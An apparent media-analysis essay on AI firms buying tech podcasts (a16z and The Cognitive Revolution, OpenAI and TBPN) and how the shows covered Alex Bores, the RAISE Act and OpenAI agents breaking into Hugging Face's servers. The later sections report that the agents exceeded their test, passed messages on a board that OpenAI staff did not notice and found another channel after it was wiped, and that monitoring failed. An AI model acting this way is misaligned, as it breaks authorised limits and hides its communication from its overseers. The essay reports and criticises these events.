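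However, owning a media outlet doesn't guarantee an audience. *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts how the firm courted reporters for years, then soured on them when they began asking critical questions about the firm and one of its companies. In 2021 it launched an online magazine, Future.com, which a Bloomberg journalist called a "snooze fest" and which closed in less than a year and a half. Turpentine, by contrast, came with shows that already had listeners.

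### Who controls The Cognitive Revolution?

Torenberg didn't name The Cognitive Revolution when he promised that Turpentine's shows would continue. Labenz had announced his own feed 13 months before Turpentine's sale to Andreessen Horowitz. If he took full ownership then, the sale didn't include any part of his show.

The feed doesn't establish who owns the podcast. In December 2025, a listing on the podcast site Moon FM credited Torenberg ahead of Labenz and described them both as hosts, although Labenz was by then usually interviewing alone. Podcast directories generally copy the feed's description, which nobody has to update after a sale. The feed also contains the episodes from 2023, but Labenz may have either kept the original feed or copied the old episodes into a new one.

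| Kind of control | What is public | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | Labenz announced his own in March 2024, but the current listing still names Torenberg and Turpentine | Who has the right to sell, redirect or close it |
| Advertising | The show has its own page for sponsors | Who signs the contracts, and whether Turpentine takes a share |
| Editorial decisions | Labenz explains his choice of guests to listeners as his own | Whether anyone else can veto an episode |

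Knowing that aipodcast.ing produces the show reveals little about who owns it, because a firm can edit and publish episodes for a client without owning them. Labenz is also an investment scout for Andreessen Horowitz, a tie that would remain even if the firm owned no part of his podcast. A short public statement about who owns the feed and who sells the advertisements would answer most of these questions. Until one is published, the best evidence of the firm's influence is how he treats its opponents.

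### Alex Bores and the campaign against him

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on the most advanced AI models. He is a computer scientist who used to work at the data company Palantir. Labenz first interviewed him about the bill in May 2025, a month after the Turpentine sale. Labenz opened the Cognitive Revolution episode *The RAISE Act* by telling listeners that poll after poll showed most voters in both parties wanted more regulation of AI.

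Bores returned for about 23 minutes of the live show in December 2025. By then he was running for Congress in Manhattan and negotiating with New York's governor over changes to the bill. He expected to know whether they had a deal by 19 December, the day the podcast version came out.

Bores said his bill would require AI companies to publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents, and hold back any model that failed their own tests. He compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which were the first to know that cigarettes cause cancer but denied it and kept selling them. Prakash Narayanan, Labenz's co-host, asked what counted as an extreme risk. Bores gave a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, caused either by an AI helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or by an AI committing a crime on its own after an innocent instruction. The risk would also have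 to be foreseeable, and the model would have to be materially more helpful than the internet.

Narayanan objected that developers already use AI for cryptocurrency trading, much of which he considered illegal, and that prosecutors do little about it. Bores answered that existing law covers people who use a model to commit a crime. He wanted to prevent disasters so bad that a court case afterwards would satisfy nobody.

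He also opposed reducing the bill to match SB 53, a California law that mainly requires transparency. He told The Cognitive Revolution that every company an identical New York law would cover already had to obey California's, so a copy would have no more effect than a 39th state ratifying a constitutional amendment that needs only 38. That is a strong argument about companies' duties, but it leaves out enforcement, since a second law could let New York's officials act when California's did not.

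Labenz then brought up the political committee attacking Bores, and named Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its backers. Bores said the committee, Leading the Future, had $100 million from them and from the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. He said it had first planned to spend $2 million against him, and then at least $10 million. These figures are his own, but The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026) also described a committee spending millions to defeat him. By that April interview, the RAISE Act had passed.

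Bores thought the committee was trying to scare other candidates away from AI regulation and to send the governor a message, since its advertisement dwelt on dysfunction in Albany, the state capital. If professionals had only wanted him to lose, he argued, they would have waited until three weeks before the primary and attacked him on whatever polled worst. Instead, the committee announced itself early and warned voters that he would regulate AI, which he said most voters want. He also said the attacks had so far brought him donations and volunteers. As a candidate, he had an obvious interest in telling the story this way. Nobody from the committee was there to respond, and Labenz had already suggested in his question that the attacks might backfire.

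The episode opened with a 31-second advertisement for Google's Gemini 3, immediately followed by Bores. Google makes the kind of models his bill was about, so it had paid to reach listeners who then heard the case for regulating it. Google probably didn't choose to pair its advertisement with Bores, because advertisements for the same service had opened episodes on a Chinese AI company and on Polish language models earlier that month.

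If Andreessen Horowitz had been vetoing critical episodes, it would be very unlikely to have let Labenz name it as a funder of the attacks, or let the show notes refer to "a16z-backed ads". The interview is therefore good evidence that the firm wasn't suppressing this subject on his show. It is much weaker evidence about who owns the show, because an owner may tolerate a critic or not notice one guest in a 99-minute episode. We also can't tell from the interview whether Labenz has ever decided against an interview to avoid trouble with the firm.

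When Labenz asked about the committee, he didn't mention that Andreessen Horowitz had bought his former network and made his former co-host a partner. He also didn't mention being a scout for the firm, a role he described to listeners the following month. If he already had that role, disclosing it would probably have made his questions look more independent.

### OpenAI buys TBPN

TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network) is a live show that John Coogan and Jordi Hays, both former startup founders, broadcast for about three hours every weekday. They announced its sale to OpenAI on air on 2 April 2026. The price was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to a Financial Times report that Futrelle cites. The show had about 70,000 viewers per episode, so a price of $200 million would be almost $2,900 per viewer. When Jeff Bezos bought The Washington Post for $250 million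 in 2013, he paid about $550 per copy of its weekday circulation.

OpenAI presumably bought TBPN for the kind of viewers it has. Coogan read out a memo in which Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff that the usual approach to corporate communications didn't suit the company. Simo valued TBPN as a place where people who build with AI talk about it every day. She promised that the show would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the sale agreement protected this.

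The memo also put TBPN in OpenAI's strategy organisation, reporting to Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. Simo wanted the team to help with OpenAI's marketing outside the programme as well, so the people commenting on the AI industry for three hours a day would also help promote one of its largest companies. A written guarantee is better than a spoken one, but the memo didn't specify who would decide whether OpenAI had broken it.

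Futrelle thought OpenAI wanted a conversation about AI without journalists, who sometimes ask questions that chief executives would rather avoid. He quoted a harsher judgement from Patrick Redford of the website Defector, who wrote that TBPN was already such a cheerleader for powerful people in technology that it was "indistinguishable from marketing". If Redford was right, the purchase may have changed the coverage very little, because the show already suited OpenAI.

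The hosts immediately addressed doubts about their independence on TBPN. "We can say whatever we want because we're live," Coogan said, adding that they had never aimed to break news. He also told viewers that Sam Altman had invested in his first company in 2013 and had once helped him out of a difficult funding negotiation with a five-minute phone call. Hays said they had sometimes criticised the industry, but that OpenAI's openness to feedback had impressed them.

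Live broadcasting makes it hard for an owner to approve each sentence. It gives less protection to decisions staff make before the programme, such as which guests to invite and how long to spend on a story, and the hosts still answer to their employer afterwards. Coogan also hoped to interview the heads of other AI laboratories. Some of them may now prefer not to appear on a competitor's show, which would narrow the range of guests even if OpenAI didn't interfere.

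### Four shows cover the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 9 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

The break-in is a useful test because OpenAI was at fault and all four shows had reason to be interested. The Andreessen Horowitz show in this comparison is MTS, an interview programme whose hosts include Theo Jaffee.

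| Show | Date | Time spent | Guests on the subject | Challenge to OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBPN | 22 July | About 14 minutes of a 32-minute digest | None | Mild |
| TBPN | 6 August | Under 9 minutes | None | Very little |
| AI in the AM | 17 August | Unknown | Adam Gleave and Alex Turner | Strong |
| MTS | After 17 August | Unknown | Ryan Greenblatt | Unknown |
| Latent Space | No podcast episode identified; newsletter for 19–21 July | Not applicable | None | Only in other people's comments |

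TBPN quickly covered the break-in, which was the main story in *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science's Golden Age* (2026), the digest of its 22 July programme. Coogan read out advice from the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who wanted labs to look for weaknesses in their own systems before running such tests. Coogan thought the agents had violated the spirit of the test. His colleague Tyler replied that OpenAI had told the agents to look for exploits, so they had arguably followed their instructions too broadly. The two agreed that they couldn't settle this without seeing the prompt, and Tyler expected full reports within a week or two.

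That was a sensible request. Two days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported similar pressure from the industry, and Brockman answered that OpenAI was still investigating. But TBPN spent much of its time on whether the agents' behaviour was impressive and whether it counted as misalignment, and little on why OpenAI's staff had failed to stop them. The full programme that day lasted 154 minutes, and TBPN's *HackingFace, White House $5B AI Science Bet, Travis Kalanick Joins* (2026) lists five guests, but the digest includes none of them in its discussion of the break-in.

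Later in the digest, Hays sensibly advised viewers to look at what venture capitalists have invested in and "understand their biases" before weighing their opinions on AI, but nobody in the digest mentioned that OpenAI owned TBPN.

The hosts returned to the story on 6 August, the day after two OpenAI employees described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. They spent eight and a half minutes on it, according to the chapter times in TBPN's *SpaceX SPV Gone Wrong, Intel's Comeback, Dylan Field Joins*. Coogan included embarrassing details, telling viewers that the agents' message board had gone "completely unnoticed by the humans running OpenAI" and that after staff wiped it, the agents found another way to communicate. But he joked about much of this, then passed on OpenAI's assurances that it was slowing its research and improving its monitoring. The segment ended with good wishes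 to everyone working on the problem.

AI in the AM hosted two critics to discuss the subject when it relaunched on 17 August. Gleave focused on the failure of monitoring, saying there were "precisely zero cases" in which the researchers running the tests noticed a problem before anyone else. According to The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced it.

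Narayanan asked Gleave almost the same question that Coogan and Tyler had debated, whether this was misalignment or a model working through its options until it reached cheating. Gleave cited tests at the UK AI Security Institute, where agents had done something unauthorised in 19 of 122 runs, though only one case was egregious. He added that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which makes agents more likely to cheat. Listeners who build agents learned roughly how often this behaviour occurs in hard tests, which nobody on TBPN's digest could have told them.

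Turner accused OpenAI of negligence and blamed employees who had known about the agents' hacking inside the company but told nobody outside. Labenz acknowledged that neither he nor Turner really knew who had known what. Justin Uberti, an OpenAI executive, was a guest that same week to talk about voice AI, so the programme kept some access to the company despite criticising it.

MTS interviewed Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, about the independent investigation that Redwood carried out with METR. The interview took place after those on AI in the AM, which were recorded while the reports were still pending. According to the episode description on a16z, Greenblatt and Jaffee discuss what the investigation found about large groups of agents, but it isn't clear from the description how hard Jaffee pressed him about OpenAI. Greenblatt was at least as well qualified as anyone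 on the other shows. His appearance counts against the idea that an investor hostile to AI regulation would keep safety researchers off its programmes.

The same firm also gave airtime to OpenAI's side. Torenberg and Ben Horowitz, the firm's other co-founder, interviewed Brockman, who, according to Bores, was funding the same political committee as their firm. On MTS, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky argued that the words people use for AI failures make those failures harder to understand.

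Latent Space covered the incident in its newsletter. *AI Cybersecurity becomes top of mind* (2026) called it the day's dominant story in its summary of Twitter, but grouped it with two new security models because the editors didn't think any one of the three deserved the headline. The newsletter relayed other people's criticism, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford's argument that the most consequential behaviour may happen inside laboratories before a model is released. None of the podcast's episode titles from August to early November mention the break-in, though the hosts may have discussed it in an episode on another topic or in one from late July.

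### Why four shows can't isolate the effect of ownership

TBPN treated OpenAI more gently than the other shows whose coverage is known in any detail, as a critic of the purchase would predict. But it also had the least time to study the case. Its hosts were reacting on 22 July to an announcement from the day before, while Gleave and Turner had almost four weeks and could draw on what OpenAI said at Black Hat.

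The shows differed in many other ways before anyone bought them. TBPN has to fill three hours a day and mostly invites founders and executives. Labenz often interviews safety researchers, and OpenAI once removed him from its red team. Coogan has liked Altman since 2013, so he might cover OpenAI the same way even if it sold TBPN.

Also, only one show here belongs to OpenAI, so we can't separate the effect of its owner from the effect of its hosts. Adding MTS doesn't help much, because its owner, Andreessen Horowitz, is an investor with a wider range of interests. The firm opposes some AI regulation but also argues for open models, which Hugging Face hosts, so the firm could have reasons to sympathise with either side.

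A better study would compare TBPN's segments about mishaps at OpenAI and at other laboratories before and after OpenAI bought the show in April 2026, counting how often the hosts questioned the company's account. Suppose they did so in 40% of OpenAI segments before the sale and 25% afterwards, while the figure for other laboratories fell from 40% to 35%. The drop for OpenAI would be 15 points, of which 5 might reflect the hosts becoming less critical in general, leaving 10 that the sale could explain. The people rating the segments would need to do so without knowing the dates, and the researcher would have to allow for some mishaps being much worse than others. TBPN had been on air for only about 16 months when OpenAI bought it, so there may not be enough earlier cases to compare.
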